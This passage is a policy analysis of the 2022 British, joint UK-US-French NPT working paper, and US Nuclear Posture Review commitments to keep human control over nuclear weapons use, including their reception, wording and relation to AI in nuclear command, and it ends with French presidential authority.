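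That paper also drew questions from the Bishop of Oxford, who sits in the House of Lords. The bishop asked when human supervision would count as an inappropriate constraint and, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), wanted an assurance that a human would be supervising whenever a British weapon system was about to take a life. According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie, answering for the government in August, restated that the ministry opposed weapons without meaningful human involvement, which could mean real-time supervision or control through preset parameters. Because the policy allows control through preset parameters, it does not guarantee human supervision at the moment of a lethal decision.

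Campaigners concentrated on the same passage. In *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 welcomed the recognition that some limit was needed, but objected that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. It also complained that the ministry had not consulted the public. The ministry had spent over 18 months consulting more than 100 experts on its ethical principles, and Article 36's managing director, Richard Moyes, sat on the advisory panel. But the ministry said the panel had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons, so the complaint stands for that policy, which Article 36 cared about most. In *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022), Drone Wars UK called the ministry's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment", and suspected that officials would cite their ethical principles to deflect criticism.

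Researchers who had commented on drafts were more favourable. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed the ministry's attention to extreme and even existential risks, and its willingness to talk to potential adversaries. They asked how it would avoid putting AI into command and control or weapons too early, and wanted it to set some red lines in advance instead of deciding everything case by case. They did not list the nuclear promise among the strategy's commitments, though it is the nearest thing in the strategy to a red line. At least three of them had also worked on *Future Proof*, which had called for a much firmer nuclear commitment.

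Specialists on nuclear risk paid the sentence more attention. Saltini pointed out that, in official documents, the government insists on human political control without examining how Britain might use AI in its nuclear systems. Saltini connects the promise to the ministry's view that machines lack contextual thinking and ethical judgement. That motive is plausible, but the ministry expressed the view in a passage about its workforce and did not give it as a reason in section 5.3.1. Saltini also found that the British debate on nuclear automation was much smaller than the one on autonomous weapons and involved only a few experts, which helps to explain why the promise attracted so little comment in 2022.

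## The joint working paper for the 2022 NPT Review Conference

In June 2022 Britain asked other nuclear states to match its promise of human control. Six weeks later France and the United States joined it in a shared version of the promise, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper for the NPT Review Conference. Human control is the seventh of the paper's nine proposals for reducing nuclear risk. The rest of the paper covers arms control, Russia, and how the three governments saw themselves as nuclear powers.

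### From the January statement to the August conference

The three governments presented their paper as a way of implementing an earlier statement that Russia and China had also agreed to. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also intended to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and prevent an arms race, according to Coventry City of Peace's *P5 Joint Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*. The Review Conference, originally planned for April 2020, had been rescheduled to open on 4 January 2022. The five states published their statement after news that the pandemic had delayed the conference again, to August.

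Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* (2022) reports that Russia made nuclear threats on 24 February and again on 27 April against any state that might interfere. Russian delegates later described these as "warnings" and as an ordinary part of deterrence. The NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022) reports that the European Union's representative said the threats, and Russia's decision to raise its nuclear alert level, undermined the credibility of Russia's January commitment.

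The conference finally opened in New York on 1 August, three days after the date on the joint paper. The United Nations' *Documents* page lists 77 working papers for the conference, and the joint paper is number 70. Three lower-numbered papers came from all five nuclear-weapon states: one on strategic risk reduction, one on peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a glossary of nuclear terms. Only the three Western states put their names to the joint paper, and Russia could hardly have joined them, given how its first paragraph describes Russia.

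Any party or group of parties can submit a working paper. Nobody votes on it or has to respond to it, and it does not bind even the governments that wrote it. A final document has more weight, because all the parties adopt it by consensus and later conferences treat its contents as commitments. The three governments hoped to get some of their ideas into the final document. They offered to work with others on elements of risk reduction "that the Review Conference could endorse", and the nine proposals follow from that offer.

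### Custodians, treaties and threats

In the first paragraph, the three governments accepted a "special charge to be responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and to work towards conditions in which the world could eliminate them. They then condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" and called on it to recommit to the principles of the January statement.

Dee (2025), in *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT*, a study for BASIC, distinguishes four ways in which governments use the word "responsibility" in NPT debates. It can be an identity that a state claims, a duty it owes, a manner of acting, or blame that it assigns to someone else. In the joint paper, the three states use all four. They call themselves "custodians" (identity), say they "shoulder" their responsibilities (duty), describe their practices as responsible (manner), and call Russia's rhetoric "irresponsible" (blame). The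 promise of human control concerns manner, because it describes how a state handles its nuclear weapons and leaves open whether the state should have them.

The second paragraph deals with disarmament and arms control. The three governments favoured reciprocal and verifiable treaties. They supported a ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and called on other states to declare moratoriums on both in the meantime. They restated their security assurances to non-nuclear parties, both "negative" assurances about not using nuclear weapons against them and "positive" ones about helping them if somebody else does. They also undertook to keep studying how to verify disarmament. They attached no warhead numbers or dates to any of this.

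The next two paragraphs of the paper distinguish Russia's threats from Western deterrence. The three governments rejected talk of nuclear use for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail", and wrote that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. They would consider using their own only in extreme circumstances of self-defence. They also conceded that work on risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations", a point non-nuclear states had made to them for years.

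The nine proposals come in the fifth paragraph:

- (i) preserving the record of non-use since 1945;
- (ii) dialogue among nuclear states, and between them and others, to prevent misreading and miscalculation;
- (iii) openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets;
- (iv) not targeting nuclear weapons at any state's territory;
- (v) procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis;
- (vi) measures to keep the weapons safe, secure and under control;
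- (vii) human control and involvement;
- (viii) secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states;
- (ix) research and talks on verifying future disarmament.

The list mixes hopes and offers with descriptions of existing practice. Items iv to vii are mostly descriptions, so the three governments could have carried them out without changing anything.

### Item vii, phrase by phrase

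In item vii, the three governments promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

The three governments introduced the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", without citing any document. The older American and British texts mainly concern who may give the order, not what a machine may do. So the policy was long-standing mainly as a practice, and what was new was that three governments wrote it down together. The phrase also made the promise easier to make, because a government that is only continuing an existing policy does not have to change any system or procedure.

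"Control" is a stronger word than "involvement". A person controls a process if they can determine its outcome or at least stop it, while someone who reads a screen or enters a code is only involved. The paper joins the two words with "and", which seems to require both at every critical step, but it defines neither. An operator "on the loop" could arguably meet both requirements.

The promise covers "all actions critical to" a decision, and each government can judge for itself which actions are critical. It is more sensible to read this as requiring people to supervise the machines involved and make the judgements that follow, as the American warning teams do, than as requiring people to perform every critical action themselves. The stricter promise would be impossible to keep, because detecting incoming missiles is surely critical to informing a president, and machines already do nearly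 all of that work.

The words "informing and executing" extend the commitment to steps before and after the decision. "Informing" covers the warning, assessment and advice that a leader receives. The commitment therefore goes further than the pledge proposed by the American AI commission, which covered only authorisation. Item vii does not forbid AI in these steps, but it requires people to keep control of the critical ones, where automation bias could do the most harm.

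The word "executing" covers automatic responses that a leader approves in advance, which the British promise had excluded only by implication. Item vii also requires people to control the steps that put a decision into effect. The system that Lowther and McGiffin imagined would violate item vii on any natural reading. A system like the Soviet Perimeter might not, because Perimeter left the final step to duty officers.

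The three governments promised human control over the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not explicitly say that a human makes the decision, but took this for granted. It would be unreasonable to conclude that a machine could decide as long as humans supplied the information and carried out the order, but the commission's proposed wording is clearer on this point.

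"Sovereign" means that each state decides for itself. The word makes clear that the three allies were not pooling control over their weapons by making a joint promise. But it refers to states, not to particular people. Item vii also lacks the British requirement of *political* control, so control by a general who had seized the arsenal would still count as human control.

The last word, "employment", limits the promise to actual use. The promise does not cover patrols, alert levels or routine maintenance unless they become critical to a decision to fire. The British promise of control "at all times" also seems broader in this respect.

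### Time, custody and the absence of AI

Items v and vi cover two dangers that human control alone would not remove. In item v, the three governments committed to maintaining "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" and consider what to do. They did not say how much time is sufficient, or whether the few minutes an American president might have in a surprise attack would be enough.

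The two items can also conflict. Automating the earlier steps would serve item v by giving a leader more time, since warnings would arrive sooner and someone could present the options faster. But it would weaken the control promised in item vii if people no longer had time to check the software's output. The three governments did not explain how they would choose between the two, and the choice is likely to become harder as the software improves.

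Under item vi, nuclear weapons are to remain "safe, secure and under persistent positive control" to prevent accidents, incidents and unauthorised detonations. Such measures would not help if a leader gave a proper order based on false information, as might have happened with the Oko alarm in 1983. Item vii does at least cover the information on which a leader would act.

The paper does not mention artificial intelligence, automation, computers or emerging technology. A delegate who read item vii without background could have taken it for another safeguard against accidents or disobedient officers. The connection with AI comes from documents published before and after the paper. In the British strategy of June, the promise of human political control appears next to a clause about AI, and the almost identical sentence in the American Nuclear Posture Review of October refers to a human "in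 the loop".

An advantage of leaving out AI is that item vii, like the British promise, can still apply after any change of software. But other governments could not learn from item vii which uses of AI the three states had considered, or whether they had discussed AI at all.

### How the three presented it in New York

On the opening day, ministers from the three governments issued a joint statement on the treaty. The UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022) introduces the working paper in a single sentence, as a description of responsible practices and an illustration of how the three would carry out the January statement. The ministers did not mention human control, and they spent more words on Russia, Iran and North Korea than on the paper.

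The word "responsible" got more attention than any of the nine items. In *Statement on the Tenth Review Conference*, Biden (2022) renewed an American commitment to be "a responsible steward of its nuclear arsenal". Two days later, the French representative recalled President Macron's view that having nuclear weapons confers an unprecedented moral responsibility, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear-Weapon States Have Special Responsibility to Advance Non-Proliferation, Disarmament*. In mid-August, about halfway through the conference, the British government added a link to the working paper to its page *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2021), as the page's update log shows.

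The conference's Main Committee I, which dealt with disarmament, began its general debate on 4 August. The French ambassador, Yann Hwang, called for risk reduction through openness about doctrine, crisis communication and dialogue between political and military leaders. The American representative, Adam Scheinman, argued that strategic risk reduction deserved special attention at this conference. He also listed things the United States was not doing, such as developing nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles or basing land-based nuclear missiles abroad, and pointed out that two other nuclear-weapon states could not make the same claims. Human control would have suited that list well, since neither Russia nor China had joined the paper, but according to the conference record, neither Hwang nor Scheinman mentioned it. This suggests that the delegations saw item vii, on human control, as a minor and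 uncontroversial part of their case.

### Russia and China answer

In *Statement by Mr. Andrey Belousov, Deputy Head of the Delegation* (2022), delivered on 5 August, the Russian diplomat drew attention to a Russian working paper, "Nuclear disarmament: an area of shared responsibility". The title suggests a different emphasis from the Western paper, in which the three states claimed a special responsibility for themselves and blamed Russia. In a separate right of reply, *Statement by Mr. Andrei Belousov, Deputy Head of the Russian Delegation*, Belousov accused Russia's critics of trying to hold it solely responsible for the decline of trust and of international security.

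The Chinese delegate, Ding Tongbing, called China's nuclear strategy "self-defensive and highly responsible" and cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States, by contrast, kept the option of first use, was developing low-yield weapons and stationed nuclear weapons overseas. Ding also objected to American proposals for talks. In China's view, the United States wanted a "crisis control guardrail" while it continued to provoke China, which confused cause and effect. That objection applies to much more than the joint paper. If China regarded Western risk reduction as a way of making confrontation safer for the United States, it might have distrusted even a harmless item such as human control when Washington proposed it as part of a package.

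### Can a nuclear state be responsible?

Many non-nuclear states considered it irrelevant which nuclear power behaved best. The delegate of the State of Palestine, Ms. Sayej, told Main Committee I that it was not the conference's business to assess whether the nuclear states were acting responsibly, because "the mere existence of nuclear weapons was irresponsible". She did not name the joint paper but rejected its premise entirely. Panico (2022) made a similar case outside the conference in *No such thing as 'nuclear responsible'*, contrasting the UN secretary-general's warning that humanity was one miscalculation away from annihilation with the nuclear states' continued faith in deterrence.

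The Arms Control Association criticised what it described as the three governments' attempt to distinguish Russia's "irresponsible" offensive threats from their own "responsible" defensive ones. Deterrence also depends on a threat, even if nobody states it during a war. In June 2022 the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a separate treaty that bans the weapons, had condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit and irrespective of the circumstances".

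This disagreement carried over into the negotiations. Mukhatzhanova (2022) explains in *10th NPT Review Conference* that most European and other Western countries wanted to condemn Russia's threats in particular. Most developing countries, along with Austria and Ireland, wanted to condemn every nuclear threat because they feared that singling out some would legitimise the general threat behind nuclear deterrence.

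Other governments were willing to discuss risk reduction but worried that it might replace disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition supported urgent measures, but warned that without a direct link to disarmament they would "at best" sustain "the illusion that humans could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". Ireland wanted measures with benchmarks, so that others could check whether the nuclear states had carried them out. Mexico was open to including risk reduction in the final document as long as it was not a substitute for disarmament, and refused to accept "mere cosmetic measures". Finland and Sweden promoted a package of risk-reduction proposals from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states to which both belonged.

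Human control came up only indirectly. Cuba's delegate said states were failing to comply with the treaty by, among other things, automating conventional weapons and increasingly linking those systems to nuclear ones. A promise limited to nuclear use would not have addressed this complaint about military automation.

The three governments give their best answer to the wider objection in their joint working paper. They wrote that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes "for as long as they continue to exist", and that risk reduction complements disarmament. On this view, the weapons will exist for some time whatever anyone thinks of them, and how their owners handle them in the meantime matters. France added that it had halved its arsenal and dismantled its land-based missiles.

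The answer works for item vii itself, because even a government that considers all nuclear weapons irresponsible has good reason to prefer that people, not software, control their use. It is less convincing for the label, because keeping humans in control is about the least one could ask of a nuclear state and requires no reduction in any arsenal. If the three governments wanted credit for human control under a treaty that obliges them to pursue disarmament, other states could fairly reply that it does not count as disarmament.

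The label has since become somewhat less common. Dee found that at a preparatory meeting in 2025 France still called itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state", and Britain called Russia an "irresponsible" one. Like Brixey-Williams and Wheeler before, Dee would rather have governments discuss what their responsibilities are. Item vii is a reasonable starting point for that discussion, because any nuclear state could adopt the practice it names without conceding anything about its rivals. The three governments made that harder by putting it in a paper that opens with an attack on one of the states whose agreement they needed.

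### The drafts and the collapse

Negotiators produced a series of draft texts on disarmament from 12 August. Mukhatzhanova writes that by the middle of the third week it was clear that none of the three main committees would agree on a report. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, then invited a small group of states to negotiate in parallel at Finland's mission to the UN, while other small groups worked on particular disputes. The third and last version of the full document came out on the evening of 25 August.

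That text, the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), contains no promise of human control, item vii of the joint paper, in its sections on disarmament and risk reduction. Those sections also omit item vi, on custody of the weapons, but they cover the joint paper's other proposals. Under the president's draft, all parties would have committed to making every effort to prevent any further use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states would have promised more dialogue and openness, crisis-proof communication lines, and to continue their practice of not targeting any state.

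The overlap shows that the conference was prepared to accept much of what the three governments had proposed, but that this did not include human control. Negotiators may not have taken these passages from the joint paper, since several of the ideas were common in NPT diplomacy.

The president's draft went further than item v on time for decisions. The nuclear-weapon states would have kept their weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels" and developed procedures "to increase the time available for decision-making". The three governments had promised only *sufficient* time, which they could claim to provide already. The draft also called for regular dialogue on "the potential implications of emerging technologies". This was its closest reference to AI, and it would have committed the nuclear-weapon states only to discussing the subject.

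The reason human control was missing is harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists several earlier drafts from the disarmament committee and its subsidiary body, and one of them could have included a sentence on human control that was later removed. Much of the bargaining also left no public record. The subsidiary bodies met without outside observers, and most of the nuclear-armed states said they would send their corrections to the committee's draft in writing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review*. Somebody may have objected to the wording, or the three governments may never have pressed for it. The second explanation is a little more likely because they did not mention the subject in their opening statements.

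The draft failed over Ukraine. Russian forces had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, and reports of shelling there came at the end of the first week. Several paragraphs of the draft expressed grave concern about the plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, Russia wanted to change one that stressed the importance of control by Ukraine's "competent authorities". Negotiators had added and then removed a direct call on Russia to return the facilities, but the removal did not satisfy the Russian delegation.

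Russia presented its amendments on the afternoon of 26 August, too late to negotiate them. Because the conference worked by consensus, one objection was enough to block the draft. According to the United Nations, Russia's delegate claimed at the closing session that many others were also unhappy with the text, and complained that "Ukraine and its sponsors" had taken the conference hostage. Many delegations did dislike the draft, but every state except Russia was ready to accept it. Mukhatzhanova thinks Russia had probably decided early on to reject any mention of Ukraine and had been waiting for the conference to fail over something else.

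Project Ploughshares' *Death by a Thousand Red Lines* argues that the divisions went much deeper than Ukraine, and the disarmament negotiations support this. The nuclear states had refused benchmarks for measuring their progress, and the only disarmament commitment with a date was for the United States and Russia to pursue a successor to their last arms treaty before it expired in 2026. Non-nuclear states were prepared to adopt the document mainly to protect the NPT after the 2015 conference failed. Even if Russia had accepted the document, the adopted text would not have included item vii, and human control would have remained a promise by three governments.

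## The United States, October 2022: the Nuclear Posture Review

The United States made the promise in its own name three months after the joint working paper, in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (NPR), which the Department of Defense published on 27 October. The department undertook on page 13 to keep a human "in the loop" in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The American AI commission had asked that the next NPR expressly rule out a launch decision by an AI system. The department's promise does not mention AI and comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental nuclear war.

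### The defence of the alert posture

The paragraph comes under the heading "Managing the Risks of Escalation and Miscalculation". Most of that section is about enemies misreading each other, for example when one side mistakes the other's war aims or crosses a threshold it did not know about. The department then discussed "unintended nuclear escalation", which accidental or unauthorised use of a weapon could cause, and described its safeguards.

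The review first says that US land-based missiles are not on a "hair trigger", citing several layers of control that guard against a launch that is accidental, unauthorised or based on bad information. It says that US sensors overlap and can survive an attack, so it expects them to detect a real attack with high confidence and give the president enough time to weigh the options. It then says that a credible response does not depend on launching under attack, and finally promises to keep a human in the loop.

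Two of these assurances are qualified. The department expected time for "full deliberation" only in "the most plausible scenarios", and it said it did not rely on launching under attack, but it kept the option. The promise about humans begins with "In all cases", so it also covers a surprise attack in which the president might have less than ten minutes. A human in the loop can do least then, because there is hardly time to question the data from sensors and computers.

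Some critics of launching under attack want the United States to take its land-based missiles off alert, so that no president could fire them on a false warning. The department rejected this in the next paragraph, arguing that lower alert levels could give an adversary more reason to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure. It presumably meant that missiles that take hours to prepare are easier targets, and that putting them back on alert in a crisis would look like preparation for a strike. That is a serious objection, but as long as the missiles can be launched within minutes, a convincing false alarm could lead to their use.

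The department also described two practices meant to reassure other states. Day to day, it aims its strategic missiles at the open ocean, and it puts only one warhead on each land-based missile so that an enemy gains less by striking first. Tomero (2022), a former Pentagon official for nuclear policy, pointed out in *NPR 2022 Recognizes Importance of Risk Reduction* that neither practice was new. The first dates from the 1990s, and the second helped the United States meet its obligations under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Tomero found no new ideas on risk reduction in the review. The interest in decision time was not new either. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) had assessed the problem in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study whose circulation the Pentagon's policy office controlled.

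### Stopping a nuclear war

Only the American commitment covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The Defense Department did not explain why it wrote "initiate and terminate", but a possible reason appears elsewhere in the review. If deterrence failed, the United States would try to end the conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible" and on the best terms it could get. To do that, a president would have to be able to stop partway through a nuclear war, which would require nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

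Stopping a nuclear exchange could well be harder than starting one. The president, or a successor, would have to be alive, in contact with the forces and able to prove their identity. They would also need to know what had exploded, where, and which forces both sides had left. The order to stop would then have to reach crews who already held valid orders to fire, over communication links that the enemy might have damaged. It could hold back weapons still in their silos and submarines and turn bombers around, but it could not recall a missile in flight. The other side would also have to learn of the halt and believe it, which requires a working line between the two capitals.

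The department's requirements for NC3 are at least consistent with this. The system must work "during and following" an attack, whether nuclear or not. It has five functions:

- detecting an attack, giving warning of it and assessing what kind it is;
- adapting nuclear plans;
- connecting the president and advisers in conference;
- receiving and carrying out presidential orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

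All five would still matter after the first launch. The second would matter more than before, because plans written in peacetime would no longer match the remaining forces.

The promise requires a person to take part in judging whether the enemy has ceased fire, and in passing on any order to stop using nuclear weapons. Software could not conclude from sensor data that the war was over and stand the forces down by itself. It also could not keep firing salvos until somebody intervened, because each launch would carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise still allows ordinary safety devices, such as a launch system that locks itself when it finds a fault, because they do not carry out a decision by the president.

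It is uncertain whether anyone could end a nuclear war in this way. Tomero thought it unclear what "the lowest level of damage" would mean in a nuclear conflict, and at what point it would stop being a meaningful aim. David Lonsdale, a British strategist, raised a related objection in *Expert Commentary on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Payne 2023), a collection of fifteen commentaries. He saw no explanation of how the administration would limit the damage, since it had decided against defending the country from Russian and Chinese missiles and its emphasis on restraint made a pre-emptive strike on enemy weapons unlikely. Lonsdale and Tomero come from opposite sides of the American debate, but both found the department vague on how a nuclear war would end. The promise to keep a human in the loop would also not help if an attack had cut communications between decision-makers and their nuclear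 forces.

### AI and the new command system

The department did not mention AI in the NPR. It came closest in its plans for the next generation of NC3, which it wanted to protect against cyberattack, weapons in space and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The planned improvements included better warning, better command posts and communication links, and "advanced decision support technology". That technology could be machine learning that ranks options for the president, or it could be a clearer display. The 2018 review had set no limit on such tools, but the 2022 promise requires a person in the loop wherever they perform actions critical to informing the president.

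Taken literally, "in the loop" is also stricter than the joint paper's "control and involvement", because it requires the process to stop until a person acts. Detection is critical to informing a president, so the wording appears to conflict with what the head of Northern Command advised in 2020, which was that humans should only be *on* the loop for detection.

This wording is too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The department defined neither "in the loop" nor "critical", and it put the first phrase in quotation marks, as it did with "hair trigger", which suggests a loose expression more than a technical standard. Satellites will still detect launches automatically, so the commitment probably means that a person must act before a detection becomes a warning to the president. Even then, an officer who forwards a computer's assessment with one click would be in the loop, and automation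 bias could make that click nearly worthless as a check.

The review mentions emerging technologies in general twice. The department wanted to experiment with them in its nuclear programmes, and said it was ready to discuss them with China. The department did not ask China or Russia for a matching promise on human control, although the AI commission had recommended doing so and Britain had made a similar appeal in June. The review's critics did not necessarily want less AI. Tomero counted machine learning among the technologies that could give the United States an edge over Russia and China, and complained that the review offered too little on innovation.

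### From the classified text to the public one

The review was well under way by the autumn of 2021. *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Richard Johnson, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, took it over that year after the Pentagon forced Tomero out. In November 2021 the Pentagon's working group invited Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, to brief it, according to *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (Kimball, 2022). The Pentagon sent the classified version to Congress in March 2022 and gave the public a three-paragraph summary.

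Scheinman (2022), in *Statement by the United States of America*, told the NPT Review Conference on 4 August that the United States had completed the review earlier that year, in consultation with allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2022) reported that the next day Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, described the review's main conclusions at a side event and promised a public version "in the relatively near future". The public version appeared almost twelve weeks later.

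The delay was probably due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon rewrote. Bugos cites media reports that the invasion led the Pentagon to redo at least parts of the National Defense Strategy, the larger document that contains the public NPR. Payne quotes a Washington Post report that the drafters acknowledged making no updates since March. Both accounts can be true if the Pentagon did the rewriting in the few weeks between the invasion and the delivery to Congress.

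The NPR shares a good deal of wording with the working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted in July. Both texts describe a process that gives the decision-maker "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Both then promise a human role in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They differ mostly in the words around these phrases.

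| | Joint working paper, July | Nuclear Posture Review, October |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of process | "deliberate" | "deliberative" |
| Who has time to decide | "leaders" | "the President" |
| Human role | "human control and involvement" | "a human 'in the loop'" |
| Whose decisions | "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" |
| Decisions about what | "nuclear weapons employment" | "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
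| Link to the past | "Consistent with long-standing policy" | none |

In the joint paper, the three governments wrote of "sovereign decisions" and took it for granted that a human would make them. By changing this to "decisions by the President", the department made the human role explicit and also tied the promise to an elected office, much as Britain had with "political" control.

The joint paper and the NPR share more than two phrases. Items iv to vii of the joint paper cover targeting, time to decide, safeguards against accidents, and human control, and the NPR covers the same four subjects in two neighbouring paragraphs. Both texts also refer to a "special charge to be responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons. Matthew Costlow, another contributor to Payne's collection, counted eight uses of "responsible" and related words in the first three pages of the NPR.

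The overlap is too great to be chance, but no official has publicly explained it, so this account is inference. Most likely, American officials wrote the shared phrases for the NPR and then offered them to the British and French. The classified review was complete four months before the joint paper, and "leaders" and "sovereign" look like changes made to fit an American sentence to three countries. The British strategy of June has none of the shared phrases, so the wording is less likely to be British in origin, though the British may still have pressed for the idea.

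Officials could instead have copied the agreed language into the public NPR over the summer, though the Washington Post's report counts against that. Both texts could also draw on an older American paper. Only the classified version could settle the question. If it already contained the sentence in March, the Pentagon had adopted its position before Britain published the first of the three promises.

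### A quiet reception

The promise attracted very little comment. Kimball did not mention it in a first analysis, and neither did the Federation of American Scientists or the Congressional Research Service in its summary for Congress. The Department of Defense's *Officials Outline Strategy in Nuclear Posture Review* (2023), a report on a public presentation by Johnson and a colleague, does not mention it either.

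People argued about the review's other decisions. As a candidate, Biden had favoured declaring that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter or answer a nuclear attack. The review kept that as a goal but rejected it for the present. The administration also cancelled a nuclear cruise missile for the navy and retired the most powerful American nuclear bomb. Kimball thought the result sent "muddled messages" about the role of nuclear weapons but welcomed the emphasis on arms control. The Federation of American Scientists called it a disappointment for arms control and risk reduction. Payne, a former Pentagon official who distrusts the disarmament movement, found it "a welcome relief" for the same reason others were disappointed, but objected to cancelling the missile.

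Officials defended the NPR as a balance between deterrence and restraint. Johnson told an Atlantic Council (2022) audience that it gave as much space to arms control and risk reduction as to deterrence and new weapons. NTI praised the department's plan for an independent review, ordered by Congress, of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning systems. The department announced the plan on the same page as the promise. The review could do more than the promise to prevent an accident, because the reviewers would examine actual equipment.

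Curtis McGiffin, who proposed an American "dead hand" with Adam Lowther in 2019, had more reason than most to object to a human in the loop. McGiffin's chapter in Payne's collection fiercely attacks the NPR, chiefly for making adversaries less afraid, but does not discuss its promise to keep a human in the loop. It cites the 2019 article only to argue that future arms control should deal with technologies that shorten the time for responding to an attack. Perhaps McGiffin saw nothing new in the promise. A later overview, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, quotes the American promise alongside the joint one and warns that such commitments do not fully address the risks.

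### One human or several

One criticism does bear on the promise, though its author did not make the connection. On the day the review was published, Drozdenko (2022) responded for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*. Drozdenko argued that Biden could have cut the risk of nuclear war at once by promising never to start one and by ending the president's sole authority to order a strike. Drozdenko was concerned about a war that begins through misunderstanding, miscalculation or mistake, which is close to the danger the department addressed on page 13. The department's remedy was to keep people in the steps before and after the president's decision, while leaving the decision itself to one person.

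Knight-Boyle gives reasons to worry about the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Richard Nixon drank heavily towards the end of his presidency. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI recovered his nuclear codes from a hospital bin, and Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. Even a healthy and careful president would have to decide under extreme pressure. In one poll, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

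The promise offers a little protection here because a person who has to carry out the order might refuse, unlike a machine. But the crews at the end of the chain can only check that an order is genuine and have no way to tell whether it is sane.

The case for sole authority starts with the risk of a surprise attack. If the law required anyone else's consent, that person would have to be alive, informed and reachable within minutes, and an enemy could block retaliation by killing them or cutting the connection. Giving the decision to one elected person also keeps it away from generals and makes clear to the forces whose order to follow. Knight-Boyle takes seriously the possibility that no better system exists.

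The need for speed is a strong argument for letting the president decide alone when retaliating under attack, but it is weak for a first strike, when the president chooses the moment. The department weakened it further by writing that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If there is time to deliberate, there is usually time to get a second person's agreement. Congress could require that agreement only for first use and leave the rules for responding to an attack unchanged.

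The remaining argument for sole authority is about deterrence. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, partly to protect allies from devastating non-nuclear attacks, and several of those allies reportedly lobbied against a "sole purpose" declaration. They might trust the threat less if a second official could veto it. The department rejected a no-first-use promise because of the danger from non-nuclear attacks. Someone who accepts that reasoning may well want to keep sole authority too, but anyone who rejects it has little reason to let one person start a nuclear war without anyone else's consent.

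## France: presidential authority and the few official words on AI

The French president has much the same power over nuclear weapons as the American president. Americans argue about that power, but French officials mostly treat it as a strength. By July 2022, when France signed the joint working paper, its leaders had explained the president's power many times and its defence ministry had published a good deal on military AI, but they had treated the two subjects separately. Britain had just included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control in an AI strategy, and the United States was about to include one in a nuclear review. France had no counterpart to either document.

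### The president's weapon

The president's authority dates from a decree of 1964, the year the first French nuclear bomber went on alert. Governments revised the decree in 1996 and 2010 and confirmed the president's authority both times, according to *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)* (Rocha, 2024), a study for a strategy institute in Lyon.

Rocha describes a very short chain of command. The president would probably consult a few senior officers and ministers, then give the order from the Jupiter command post under the Élysée Palace. The order goes to the chief of the defence staff, who has the forces carry it out, and each step requires authentication codes. A parallel chain under the prime minister is meant to ensure that a genuine order can always get through, that only the president can give one, and that the forces follow the president's plans.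 If the normal networks fail, a last-resort system called Syderec can send the order through separate antennas and tethered balloons. As Rocha describes it, Syderec only transmits the president's order, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system dealt with the loss of a headquarters by transferring the authority to launch.

Gen. Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the defence staff, told the National Assembly's defence committee in January 2023 that the president decides directly on doctrine, equipment, alert levels and use (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, à huis clos, du général d'armée Thierry Burkhard*, 2023). He added that only the president can express the doctrine, and that the armed forces work from a speech Emmanuel Macron gave on 7 February 2020. A French ministry that published its own rule on AI and nuclear weapons would have come close to overstepping the president's authority, a difficulty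 the British and American defence ministries did not face.

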